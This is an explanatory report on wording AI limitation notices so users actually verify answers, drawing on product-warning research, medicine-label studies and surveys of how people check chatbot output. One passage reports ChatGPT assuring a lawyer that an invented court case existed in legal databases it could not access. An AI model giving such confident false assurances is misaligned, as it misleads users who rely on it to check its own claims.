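# How to Word Notices About AI Limitations So That Users Act on Them

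## What must a notice about AI limitations achieve?

A limitation notice is a short text in an AI product saying that the system can be wrong, or where users should not rely on it. Chatbots need one because they generate text from patterns in their training data, and some of that text is false. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* lists the usual failures: wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations, and references to sources that do not exist. OpenAI also concedes that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, which leaves little in the answer itself to alert the reader to the error.

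### The notices themselves

The best-known notices sit in small type on the chat screen. The blog post *AI Disclaimers* (mvark, 2024) lists several copied in June 2024. OpenAI's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic's was "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." Google's notice for Gemini was longer. It mentioned inaccurate information about people and ended with the same request to double-check. Perplexity and Cohere had no explicit notice.

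Google has used other wordings for Gemini. A January 2025 screenshot in Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of design examples, shows "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it". BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the same sentence as a permanent footnote to conversations. But the footer in 500 Yojanas' *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*, a personal blog post, contains only the words of that title and doesn't ask users to do anything. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, carried a small "Check important info" in April 2025. In November, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025), Google was testing a much larger "Double-check important information" and a suggestion to look in more than one place.

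ChatGPT's early notices did not include a request to check its answers. The opening screen of the free research preview, which *ChatGPT Disclaimers* reproduces, warned that the system "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information" and was not meant to give advice. The 2023 footer said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information". By mid-2024 OpenAI had added "Check important info".

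OpenAI added a different kind of wording. *System-focused wording* describes the system, as in "ChatGPT can make mistakes", "may produce inaccurate information", or the statement on Groq's chatbot that accuracy "cannot be guaranteed". *User-focused wording* states what the reader should do or is responsible for, as in "Check important info", "Check the policy before you apply", or the request on the chatbot Pi not to rely on its information. Most of the footers above combine the two. In the 2025 Gemini line, the word "so" makes the first half a reason for the second.

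The grammar of a sentence in a notice does not always show what the sentence does. The October 2025 version of Microsoft's terms of use for its Copilot assistant included the line "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", which describes the product but works as a limit on what the reader may do with it. TechSpot reported that the same terms included "Use Copilot at your own risk", which is phrased as an instruction but makes the reader responsible without giving them anything to do. After the wording drew criticism in April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" and promised to change it, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026).

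Companies keep their more precise advice at least one click away from the chat. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to treat Gemini's answers as medical, legal or financial advice. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* tells users to scrutinise high-stakes advice and to open the sources Claude cites, since the original page may hold context that the summary left out. This advice is much more useful than "double-check responses", but only to users who find it.

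### From notice to action

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues introduced the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP, in 1999 to describe what happens between a warning on a product or machine and a safe act. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. In the later version that Mayhorn and Wogalter describe in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010), the receiver has to notice the warning, keep paying attention to it, understand and remember it, find that it fits her beliefs and attitudes, be motivated enough to make the effort, and act. Any of these stages can be a bottleneck, as Conzola and Wogalter point out in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (2001). Only the last stage, doing what the warning asks, counts as compliance.

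Losses along such a chain compound. If four in five readers got through each of the six links, about 26 in 100 would reach the end (0.8 to the sixth power). Perfecting one link would raise that to about 33. Better wording helps only at the links where readers drop out because of the wording, and the easiest way to find those links is to follow one reader through the chain.

Suppose an employee asks her company's HR chatbot how many unused holiday days she can carry into next year. The chatbot answers ten, but the policy allows only five. A notice below the answer reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important info."

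The user first has to see the notice, and wording does little to help with that. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews experiments showing that large bold print, contrast, colour and borders make people more likely to notice a warning, and that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one study, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were handling. Grey type at the foot of a chat window is nearly the opposite of what these findings support. Wording can still help attract attention if the notice starts with a signal word such as "Caution" or includes the reader's name, which raised compliance in one experiment.

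A seven-word notice takes little effort to read, so its length rarely stops a user from reading it. Repetition might, because people notice a warning less the more often they see it.

The wording of a notice matters most for whether users understand it. Wogalter and colleagues divide an effective warning into four parts: a signal word, the hazard, the consequences, and a directive for avoiding them. A part can be left out if the others make it obvious. They want each part to be explicit, so a chemical label should name severe lung injury instead of saying "you could be injured", and should name the type of protective equipment to wear. By that standard, the chatbot footer has a vague hazard, no consequence and a vague directive. Users can't tell from it whether a holiday balance is "important info" or what to check it against. "Check the policy before you apply" specifies both what to check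 and when.

People sometimes check AI output in ways that don't work. In 2023, a New York lawyer who had cited invented cases in a court filing had tried to check whether one of them was real by asking ChatGPT. In a reply quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, ChatGPT said that the case existed and was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, though it had no access to either. Willison thought that one sentence in a footer was nowhere near enough to protect people from this kind of mistake.

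If our employee understands the notice, she almost certainly believes it as a general claim. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said never. Users and non-users held this view at similar rates. System-focused wording therefore mostly repeats what people already believe. But our employee does not believe that *this* answer, a plain number in a polite sentence, is one of the mistakes, and a static notice gives her no reason to think so because it is the same under every answer.

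She next weighs the time, effort or money that following the warning takes. To check the answer, she must find, open and search the policy, which is the work she used the chatbot to avoid. Some respondents in Kelley and colleagues' study skipped checks for this reason, and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others skipped them because the task did not matter or because the tool had usually been right before. A notice can make checking quicker by linking to the right paragraph, and make it seem more worthwhile by stating a consequence, such as the company refusing the extra five days, but wording cannot make a check quick if it takes half an hour.

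The notice has worked if she opens the policy and reads "five". It is hard to know how often this happens, because compliance is expensive to observe. Wogalter and colleagues call compliance the ideal measure but note that researchers commonly use intentions, ratings and recall instead. The survey did not observe compliance either. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 25% described comparing the answer with another source. Respondents also marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. Four people marked "Verify the results" as helpful for every one who marked it unhelpful, while the ratio for "AI can make mistakes" was 1.5 to one. This is evidence of which phrase people prefer, but people may like a phrase and still not take the extra step of checking.

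### Doubting, checking, relying, trusting

The goal of a notice should be more specific than making people "more careful", because that phrase covers several things that can change independently. *Trust* is an attitude towards the system. *Scepticism* is a readiness to think that an answer may be wrong. *Verification* is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds an error. *Reliance* is letting the answer affect a decision.

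Doubting a chatbot, relying on it, checking its answer and reaching the right conclusion are different things, and a study that measures one has not measured the others. The employee can doubt the figure of ten days and still book the holiday because she is in a hurry, so a notice that raises scepticism may not change her decision. She can trust the chatbot and still open the policy because her manager will ask; one of Kelley's respondents reported checking "Always as I am responsible for the results." She can check the answer against last year's policy and reach the wrong conclusion. She can also distrust the chatbot so much that she ignores it when it is right.

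Less reliance is not always better, either. Suppose the HR chatbot answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, and an employee answering from memory gets 60 right. If she follows every chatbot answer, she gets 90. If an alarming notice makes her stop using the chatbot, she gets 60. If it makes her replace a random fifth of the chatbot's answers with her own, she gets 84. She gets more than 90 only if a good share of the answers she rejects are among the ten wrong ones, or if she checks. If she checks 20 answers that matter, five of them wrong, and the policy settles each one, she gets 95. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers score it with formulas that count both overreliance and underreliance.

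*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people searched for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, each extra unit of trust went with about 31% lower odds of a correct final answer (a coefficient of −0.37 on the log-odds scale). When the chatbot was right, more trust went with higher odds. Each extra unit of literacy about chatbots went with about 50% higher odds when the first answer was wrong. Participants brought their trust with them to the experiment, so this does not prove that lowering it would change anyone's accuracy. Still, it suggests that a notice that only made people trust the system less would improve their accuracy when the system is wrong and reduce it when the system is right. Microsoft gives a related warning with its own Gemini example, that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test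 them with actual users.

### How common are they?

Footers are close to standard on the big chatbots. Disclaimers inside the answers are another matter, and the evidence on them conflicts.

*A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) reports how often AI models' answers explicitly state that the model is not a medical professional. The researchers gave each model 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, submitting each item three times. For text questions, the share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

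A recount confirms the text figures. The four 2025 models had rates of 0, 0, 2.1 and 1.8%, which average to 0.97%. The years refer to when the models were released. The team asked all the questions in early 2025, and "2022" is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. So the trend for text is probably real, though a regression line through four yearly averages is weak evidence for its exact slope.

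The image figure is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report a drop from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, are 26.9% on mammograms, 68.8% on chest X-rays and 26.0% on skin. Weighting the four models equally gives roughly 10% for 2025, which is a fall of about half since 2023.

Other studies find far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On image questions, the overall rate dropped to 28%, and those two models included none. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. Sharma and colleagues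 had found rates between 0 and 11.7% on mammograms for versions of GPT-4o. These differences probably come from the prompts, the interface and the counting rules, so no single percentage describes how often AI models include medical disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues counted only system-focused disclaimers, meaning sentences in which the model called itself an AI or denied being qualified to advise on medical matters. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, the most common user-focused wording in medicine, so an answer that sent a patient straight to the emergency room could score as having no disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, an evaluation of 908 answers from four models, put disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale instead.

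Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through their programming interfaces, which do not show the consumer app's footer. Most deployers, the organisations that put an AI system in front of users, get their models the same way. The HR department with the holiday chatbot gets no "Check important info" notice from OpenAI or Google and cannot count on the model to add a caution, so it has to write its own notice.

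## How much do product warnings change what people do?

Deployers who write their own notices can draw on nearly sixty years of research into warnings on other products, from drain cleaner to cigarettes. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration guide, reviews that research. Many of the studies did not measure whether people complied with the warnings, but enough did for other researchers to conduct meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate experiments into one estimate.

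An early meta-analysis of 15 studies with 79 experimental conditions found that warnings made both students and non-students behave more safely, although compliance varied a lot and the warning backfired in a few studies. Argo and Main's 2004 meta-analysis of more than 44 studies looked at which features of a warning matter at which stage. According to Andrews's summary, people paid more attention to a warning if it was vivid, if it was on the product itself, or if they did not know the product well. None of the features that Argo and Main examined affected comprehension.

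The largest of these meta-analyses, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi et al., 2017), covers 243 effect sizes from 66 articles, more than three times as many as any earlier one. It separates labels meant to get people to cut down or stop, such as cigarette warnings, from labels meant to get people to use a product safely, such as "wear gloves". The numbers below are correlations, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 would mean it completely determined the outcome.

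| Stage | Labels asking people to cut down or stop | Labels about safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgment | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

When labels ask people to cut down or stop, more people notice and understand the label than change their minds, and fewer still change what they do, much as one would expect from the C-HIP model. Safe-use labels start out the same way, but their effect on behaviour (.39) is the largest in the column.

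A correlation of .18 means that the label accounts for only about 3% of the variation in behaviour (.18 squared), but an effect of that size can still matter. If half of all people do the safe thing, counting those with and without a label together, a correlation of .18 corresponds to 41 in 100 people doing it without the label and 59 in 100 with it. A correlation of .39 corresponds to about 30 and 70. These conversions assume two groups of equal size and are only illustrations, but they show why a public health agency might be happy with .18 and why a company relying on a label as its only safeguard should not be.

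Safe-use labels may do better because someone who obeys "wear gloves" still gets the drain unblocked, while someone who obeys a smoking warning has to give up cigarettes. Measurement may also matter, since researchers can watch people put on gloves a minute after reading a label, whereas cutting down on smoking takes weeks and happens out of sight. The table doesn't show whether these explanations are right, because the correlations for different stages can come from different experiments, so the columns don't follow one group of people from noticing to acting.

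### Intentions and purchases

Newer syntheses on soft drinks, food and e-cigarettes show how much the apparent impact of product warnings depends on what researchers count as an effect.

Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary drink warnings*, pooled 23 experiments with 16,241 people. They report effects as *d*, the difference in standard deviations between groups with and without a warning. Warnings had large effects on whether people noticed a label (0.83), on negative emotions (0.69) and on thinking about health (0.65). The effect was −0.32 on what people said they would buy in an imaginary shop, −0.30 on how likely they said they were to buy or drink the product, and −0.17 on real purchases or choices. The last effect is about .08 on the correlation scale, less than half of the .18 in Purmehdi and colleagues' table.

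The effect on real choices was about half the effect on imaginary ones. This ratio is rough, because only four experiments with 1,407 people measured real choices and the margins of error overlap. But it is a reason to be cautious about a notice that has done well only in a questionnaire.

Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2020) report a larger figure for food and alcohol in *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food*. People were 26% less likely to choose a product with a health warning, so if 50 in 100 would normally pick it, 37 would with the label. But some of these choices were hypothetical, and only one of the 14 trials measured what people ate or drank. All the trials took place online or in a laboratory and measured the outcome straight after one exposure. The evidence on front-of-pack food warnings in general has the same limits. *Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package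 Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior* covers seven studies of warning labels, which had mixed results. Six of them took place in virtual shops.

*Effectiveness of Text-Only E-Cigarette Warnings* (Jang and colleagues, 2025) combined 24 studies with 22,549 people but included no measure of behaviour. The largest effect (0.95) was on how effective people thought the warnings were. Intentions to quit rose by 0.34, while intentions to vape fell by only 0.14. UNC Hussman, the journalism school of one of the researchers, announced in *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* that the warnings were "effective in discouraging vaping". That may be true, but the synthesis did not test whether people vaped less.

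Field evidence is more limited but in some ways more encouraging. Researchers put up posters in Guatemalan school stores about the sugar in soft drinks and compared purchases with those at a control school. *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters v. control posters were associated with reductions* reports about five grams less sugar per transaction, a fifth of the recommended daily limit for adolescents. The students' opinion of how healthy the drinks were did not change. People can apparently act on a warning without first changing their opinion of the product, which fits the odd last row for safe-use labels above. The comparison is weak, though, because there was only one control school.

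The same researchers cite a before-and-after evaluation from Chile, where the volume of sugary drinks purchased fell by 23.7% after a law on food labels and advertising. The warning labels were only one part of that law. Andrews reports that pregnant women in the United States who were light drinkers cut their drinking slightly six months after warning labels appeared on alcohol. Frequent drinkers, who had more reason to change, found the labels less believable than occasional drinkers did. Clarke and colleagues conclude from the tobacco literature that warnings on cigarette packs reduce smoking and that pictures with text work better than text alone, although cigarette warnings also become less effective with repetition.

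*Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviewed disclaimers that governments require in advertisements and found no evidence that they benefit consumers. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view that warnings help, because people see an advertisement long before they use the product, when they can't yet act on a warning, whereas they have the label on a bottle of drain cleaner in hand as they pour. An AI notice could resemble either, depending on where the deployer puts it.

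### Which part do people act on?

The four parts that Wogalter and colleagues recommend (signal word, hazard, consequences, instruction) also appear in the American standard for safety labels, ANSI Z535.4. The standard uses "danger" for situations that will cause death or serious injury, "warning" for those that could, and "caution" for those that may cause minor or moderate injury. But when Peres, Thomas and Tharpe, in *Symbol Designs And Signal Words*, asked workers what "caution" and "warning" meant, few gave the correct definitions.

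An experiment that removes parts of a warning and observes what people do is more useful here than a survey. *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010) describes one in which 187 psychology students had to install memory in an old Macintosh. They were supposed to unplug the power cord, flip out a support foot, and wear a wrist tether that discharges static electricity. Students looked at the manual for either 15 seconds or five minutes, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and then did the installation without the manual.

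Some students found a full label inside the computer, with "Caution", the three instructions and a picture for each. Some found a general label with "Caution" and the sentence "Incorrect installation can damage your computer." Others found an unreadable, blurred copy of the full label, or no label. Smith recorded which steps each student carried out.

| Label | Unplugged the cord | Used the support foot | Wore the tether | Average steps out of 3 |
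|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 44% | 18% | 1.05 |
| General | 29% | 43% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Blurred | 48% | 56% | 17% | 1.20 |
| Full | 80% | 69% | 35% | 1.84 |

Only the label that listed the steps clearly changed behaviour. The general label, which had a signal word and a consequence but no instruction, did slightly worse than no label on every step, though the differences were small enough to be chance. An illegible label did at least as well as the general one, perhaps because its layout reminded students of the manual.

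Smith's experiment is the closest thing in the product literature to a comparison of system-focused and user-focused wording. Like "AI can make mistakes", the sentence "Incorrect installation can damage your computer" does not tell the reader what to do. But the experiment has problems. The full label also had pictures, so the instructions may not explain the whole effect. Each combination of label and reading time had only 17 to 27 students. Many students doubted that such an old computer still worked, so they had little reason to protect it. And everyone had to unplug the cord to open the machine, so unplugging it is a poor measure of caution.

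Stating a consequence does seem to help for soft drinks. In Grummon and Hall's analysis, health warnings such as "Beverages with added sugar contribute to obesity" reduced hypothetical purchases by 0.35, against 0.18 for warnings such as "High in sugar". Only two experiments tested the "High in sugar" type, so the difference is far from certain. Jang and colleagues found that warnings about health harms raised intentions to quit vaping more than warnings about addiction did (by 0.17), though the two types had equal effects on intentions to vape.

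Unlike a warning for Smith's computer, a soft drink warning needs no instructions, because everyone already knows how to avoid buying a soft drink. The reader lacks only a reason, which the warning gives her by naming the consequence. The student with the memory chip needs to know what steps to take, as does the employee who reads "AI can make mistakes" under her holiday balance.

*Effects of Explicitness in Conveying Severity Information in Product Warnings* (Laughery, Rowe-Hallbert and colleagues, 1991) distinguishes *explicitness*, which is how specifically a warning describes an injury, from *severity*, which is how bad the injury is. "May burn your skin" is more explicit than "may cause harm", and blindness is a more severe injury than a mild rash.

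Companies have a commercial reason to keep warnings vague. In *Effects of Warning Explicitness on Consumer Product Purchase Intentions*, 66 people rated and ranked products that differed in price, quality and warning label, and were more likely to choose the ones with vaguer warnings. *Purchase intentions for products as related to preferences for explicitness in warnings* reports four experiments that also found a preference for products with vague warnings, although it reversed for one product and the amount of detail often made little difference. Both papers measured intentions to buy, so they don't show whether explicit warnings make people more careful. They do suggest that a vendor worried about sales and a deployer worried about errors may want different notices.

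Adding visual emphasis to a warning does not necessarily make people follow it. *The Impact of Hazard Statement Design Elements in Procedures* (Hendricks, Peres and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of hazard statements in written work procedures, one in a laboratory and one in a realistic simulation. Neither boxing nor highlighting the statements improved adherence, and an alert icon (a triangle with an exclamation mark) was associated with lower adherence in both studies. Peres said in Texas A&M's *Use of alert icons shown to worsen worker adherence to hazard statements* that this result surprised the team enough that they collected more data before presenting it. In the study with Thomas and Tharpe, people behaved the same whether the symbol showed the hazard, the consequence or the precaution.

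These results conflict with the general advice to make warnings conspicuous, and the team does not yet know why. Perhaps people following a list of steps treat a decorated box as an interruption and skip to the next step.

### Placement and effort

In the University of Michigan's *Product warning labels*, Frantz describes label readers as highly goal-directed people who look for the part that helps them finish the task and filter out the rest. Frantz gave people mock drain cleaner and wood sealant with labels that differed in where the safety information appeared, how explicit it was, and whether it was a paragraph or a numbered list. If people read only what helps them do the job, they are most likely to read a precaution when it is written as one of the steps.

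Other experiments that Smith summarises support this. People complied more when the warning was on the product than when it was on the box or in the manual, and when it physically got in the way of the task. On-product placement was the only way to reach experienced users. In a survey of 365 people, 59% said they had read the manual for the car they drove most, and those readers claimed to have read about 53% of it. If the others read nothing, the average respondent had read about a third of the text. A chatbot's help page is like a manual, so a company that puts its best advice there will probably miss many users.

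A warning in the right place can also remind people of something they already know. In Smith's experiment, students who had no label and little time to read the manual completed an average of 0.50 of the three steps. Those who only had the full label completed 1.29, those who only had five minutes with the manual completed 1.59, and those who had both completed 2.39. The label added about 0.8 steps either way, so it helped even people who had read the instructions. Similarly, Purmehdi and colleagues found across studies that labels were more effective (.49) when other communication had prepared people for them. An employer could do both by explaining in training where to find the holiday policy and then mentioning the policy in the notice.

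Warnings don't help much if complying is too much trouble. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) describes a sign warning that a door was broken and could injure people who used it. The sign had almost no effect unless there was another door a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased goggle use only when the goggles were right beside the court, and a warning on a spray bottle worked when gloves came with the bottle.

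McKenna (1988), in *Warning compliance*, tested the effect of effort directly. Students doing a chemistry task read a warning to wear a mask and gloves, and fewer complied when doing so took more effort. Students were also more likely to comply if another person in the room did, and less likely if that person ignored the warning, whether the effort was high or low. Social influence is also one of the stronger contextual factors in Purmehdi and colleagues' analysis (.33).

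Smith's results show that effort affects whether people follow a step, even within a single label. The full label gave students the same kind of instruction for each step, yet 80% unplugged the cord and only 35% wore the tether, which they had to wrap around a wrist and clip to bare metal. Even among students who also read the manual for five minutes, 48% did not wear it. Unfamiliarity probably contributed too, since most people have worn gloves but few have worn an antistatic tether.

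In Andrews's summary of Argo and Main's meta-analysis, by contrast, people complied more when compliance was more burdensome. The experiments are better evidence on this point because a meta-analysis compares different products. Products that demand elaborate precautions also tend to be more dangerous, so people may be responding to the danger. Andrews's one-line summary may also have the direction wrong.

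### Which kind of label is an AI notice?

"Check the policy before you apply" is a safe-use instruction. The reader keeps using the product and adds a step, like wearing gloves to use drain cleaner. "Do not use this chatbot for medical advice" is more like a cigarette warning, because following it means giving up a use the reader may want. The correlation of .18 is therefore the more sensible guide to how much it can change behavior. "AI can make mistakes" is like Smith's general label, and there is no reason to expect it to have a larger effect.

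"Check important info" is harder to classify. It has the form of a safe-use instruction, but it is general, like "read the label" and "consult your doctor", which Andrews says people understand less well than specific information. Andrews also warns against making a disclosure longer to make it more specific, because people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better. "Check the policy before you apply" follows both pieces of advice, since it is specific and has six words.

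The .39 for safe-use labels is probably too optimistic for an AI notice, even a well-written one. Putting on gloves takes a few seconds, while looking up a policy can take as much time as the chatbot saved. Checking an answer is also less reliable protection than wearing gloves, because an employee can check and still miss the error. And most of these experiments, including all 26 in Grummon and Hall's review, tested a warning in a single session, while an office worker may see the same footer thirty times a day.

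Suppose the effects of product warnings did carry over to notices about AI. About a quarter of the people in Kelley and colleagues' survey described comparing AI answers with another source. At that rate, if an AI gave 100 employees the wrong holiday balance, 25 would check it without any notice. An effect of .18 would raise that to about 42, and an effect of .39 to about 64. Even with the larger effect, 36 employees would still book holidays they don't have.

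## What wording do patients understand and follow on medicines?

Instructions like "Check the policy before you apply" are most similar to those on medicine bottles, where the reader also wants to use the product and needs to know how to use it correctly. A prescription drug can come with three kinds of text. The pharmacy sticks a short label on the bottle with directions for taking the medicine. The manufacturer encloses an insert, called a patient information leaflet in Europe, that lists side effects and includes much other information. For some drugs with serious risks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires a boxed warning, written mainly for doctors.

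### Two tablets, twice a day

Terry Davis of Louisiana State University, Michael Wolf of Northwestern University and colleagues showed five prescription labels to 395 adults in the waiting rooms of clinics that serve mostly low-income patients, and asked how they would take each medicine. Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* reports that patients understood the labels 67.1% to 91.1% of the time, depending on the drug. According to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*, 46.3% of the patients misunderstood at least one label, as did 37.7% of those with adequate literacy.

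The researchers then checked whether patients who could state an instruction could also carry it out. The label on a cough medicine read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Among patients who read at or below a sixth-grade level, 70.7% stated this correctly, but only 34.7% could count out a day's dose with candy pills. The usual mistake was two pills instead of four. (The opening lines of the Patient Care Online article apply these figures to patients in general, but they describe only the low-literacy group.)

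Wolf attributed the errors to the awkward wording, not to the patients' arithmetic. The label gives two numbers without telling the reader to multiply them. "Check important info" also leaves out a step, since an employee could repeat it perfectly and still not know which document to open. Anyone testing a notice should therefore give users an answer from the chatbot and watch what they do next, because asking them what the notice means will overstate how well it works.

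### Morning and bedtime

Researchers next tried to remove the hidden step. They showed ten label instructions to 359 patients in Shreveport, Chicago and New York, and a panel rated how well the patients understood them.

| How the label gave the time | Patients who understood |
|---|---|
| Part of the day ("morning") | 89% |
| Exact time of day | 77% |
| Times per day ("twice") | 61% |
| Hours between doses | 53% |

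Fewer patients understood an exact time than "morning", even though an exact time is more precise. Perhaps "morning" works better because it is already part of the patient's day. If so, the best wording links the action to a moment the reader will recognise, such as "before you apply".

Wolf and colleagues built on this kind of research to create the Universal Medication Schedule, which is set out in *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Every instruction uses one or more of four times: morning, noon, evening and bedtime. "Take 1 tablet twice daily" becomes "take 1 tablet in the morning and 1 tablet at bedtime". In an experiment with 500 patients, those who saw the new instructions were 33% more likely to interpret them correctly. Patients who also saw a picture of the dose and timing did slightly worse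 than those who saw only the new text. However, *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, includes a trial in which explicit schedules brought no significant gain.

Plain wording also helps on the warning stickers that pharmacists add to bottles. Northwestern University's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010) describes an experiment in which 500 patients saw nine warnings in one of three versions. Patients interpreted the warnings correctly 80.3% of the time with the standard wording, 90.6% with simplified wording, and 92.1% with simplified wording and icons. The icons made no clear difference overall, though they helped patients with weaker reading skills. Wolf suggested that pharmacies could drop many of the stickers, because each one distracts patients from the instructions that matter.

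Simplifying often means replacing an abstract noun with something the patient can do. One study in the systematic review recommended replacing "prolonged or excessive exposure" with "limit your time in the sun", and "external" with "on your skin". *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (Davis, Wolf and colleagues, 2006) found that patients at every literacy level understood single-step instructions better than multi-step ones.

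*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies, describes a test of a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Of 710 consumers, 98.2% understood that they should give a first dose, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling the emergency services. A chatbot notice that gives users one check to do will probably work better than one that tells them to open the source, compare it with the answer and report any error.

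### Does clearer wording make people take their medicine?

Patients can understand a label and still not take the pills. The most informative trial on this ran from 2009 to 2012 at eight health centres in northern Virginia. A pharmacy put either its usual label or a redesigned one on the bottles of 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure. The redesigned label had the four standard dosing times, larger type and more white space.

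After nine months, 85.9% of patients with the new label could correctly report how to take their medicines, compared with 77.4% of those with the usual label. The new label's effect on whether patients took their medicines as prescribed was much less clear. By pill count, 33.8% of the new-label group and 28.0% of the usual-label group did so, a difference that could be due to chance.

Patients with limited literacy were an exception. With the new label, their odds of being adherent by pill count were about five times as high, although the margin of error runs from almost no benefit to a 22-fold increase. Misunderstanding probably kept these patients from taking their medicines correctly, so clearer wording could help them. Most of the others had little to misunderstand, because more than 90% of the prescriptions were refills and three-quarters of the medicines were for once-a-day use, with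 no instruction like "twice daily" to misread. The trial also lost many participants, including more than half of the English speakers.

A survey may overstate how many people follow a notice. In the trial, about 82% of patients were adherent according to their own reports, compared with about 31% according to researchers' pill counts. The 75% of people in Kelley and colleagues' survey who said they check AI output at least sometimes could be overstating it in the same way.

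Drug Topics' *Can Patient-Centered Prescription Labels Increase Medication Adherence?* (2023) reports a more encouraging result. After a pharmacy organisation with eight shops redesigned its labels, the share of days for which patients had enough medicine rose from 76.5% to 88.4% among 1,157 people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. But there was no control group, so something else may have caused the rise, and patients may not have taken all the medicine they collected.

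Clear wording mainly helps people who would follow the instruction if they understood it. It can't do much for a patient who skips pills because they make her ill or cost too much, or for an employee who knows which policy to open but doesn't have time to read it.

### "Common" and "rare"

Unlike bottle labels, inserts have to tell patients how likely each side effect is. A 1998 European guideline recommended five terms for this, each with a fixed meaning. A "very common" side effect affects more than one patient in ten, and a "common" one between one in a hundred and one in ten. The bands for "uncommon", "rare" and "very rare" are each ten times lower than the one before, so a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than one patient in 10,000.

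Readers don't know these meanings and take the words to mean much higher risks. Berry, Knapp and Raynor ran four studies with more than 750 people and concluded that the words led to "gross overestimation of risk" (*Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, Lancet, 2002). In a later experiment in Leeds, researchers told 120 patients on cholesterol-lowering statins about one side effect of their medicine, in words or in numbers, and asked how likely they thought it was.

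| Side effect | True rate | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 2.5% | 34.2% ("common") | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 18.0% ("rare") | 2.1% |

Patients who read "common" estimated the risk of constipation about 14 times too high, and those who read "rare" estimated the risk of pancreatitis 450 times too high. Estimates were much more accurate with numbers, but patients who had just read "0.04%" still estimated the risk about 50 times too high on average. A few very high guesses can pull up an average like this, and some patients may have thought that their own risk was above average.

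Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten randomised trials and found the same pattern. Numbers also made people more willing to take the medicine, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for common side effects. People were reporting what they intended to do, straight after reading and nearly always about an imaginary prescription. Two British research groups ran all ten trials.

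An American experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, supports the finding, though the gap varied by side effect. People who read a description in words estimated the chance of fever at 41.4%, while those who read a number estimated it at 15.4%. For headache and fatigue, the two groups' estimates differed by only four or five percentage points.

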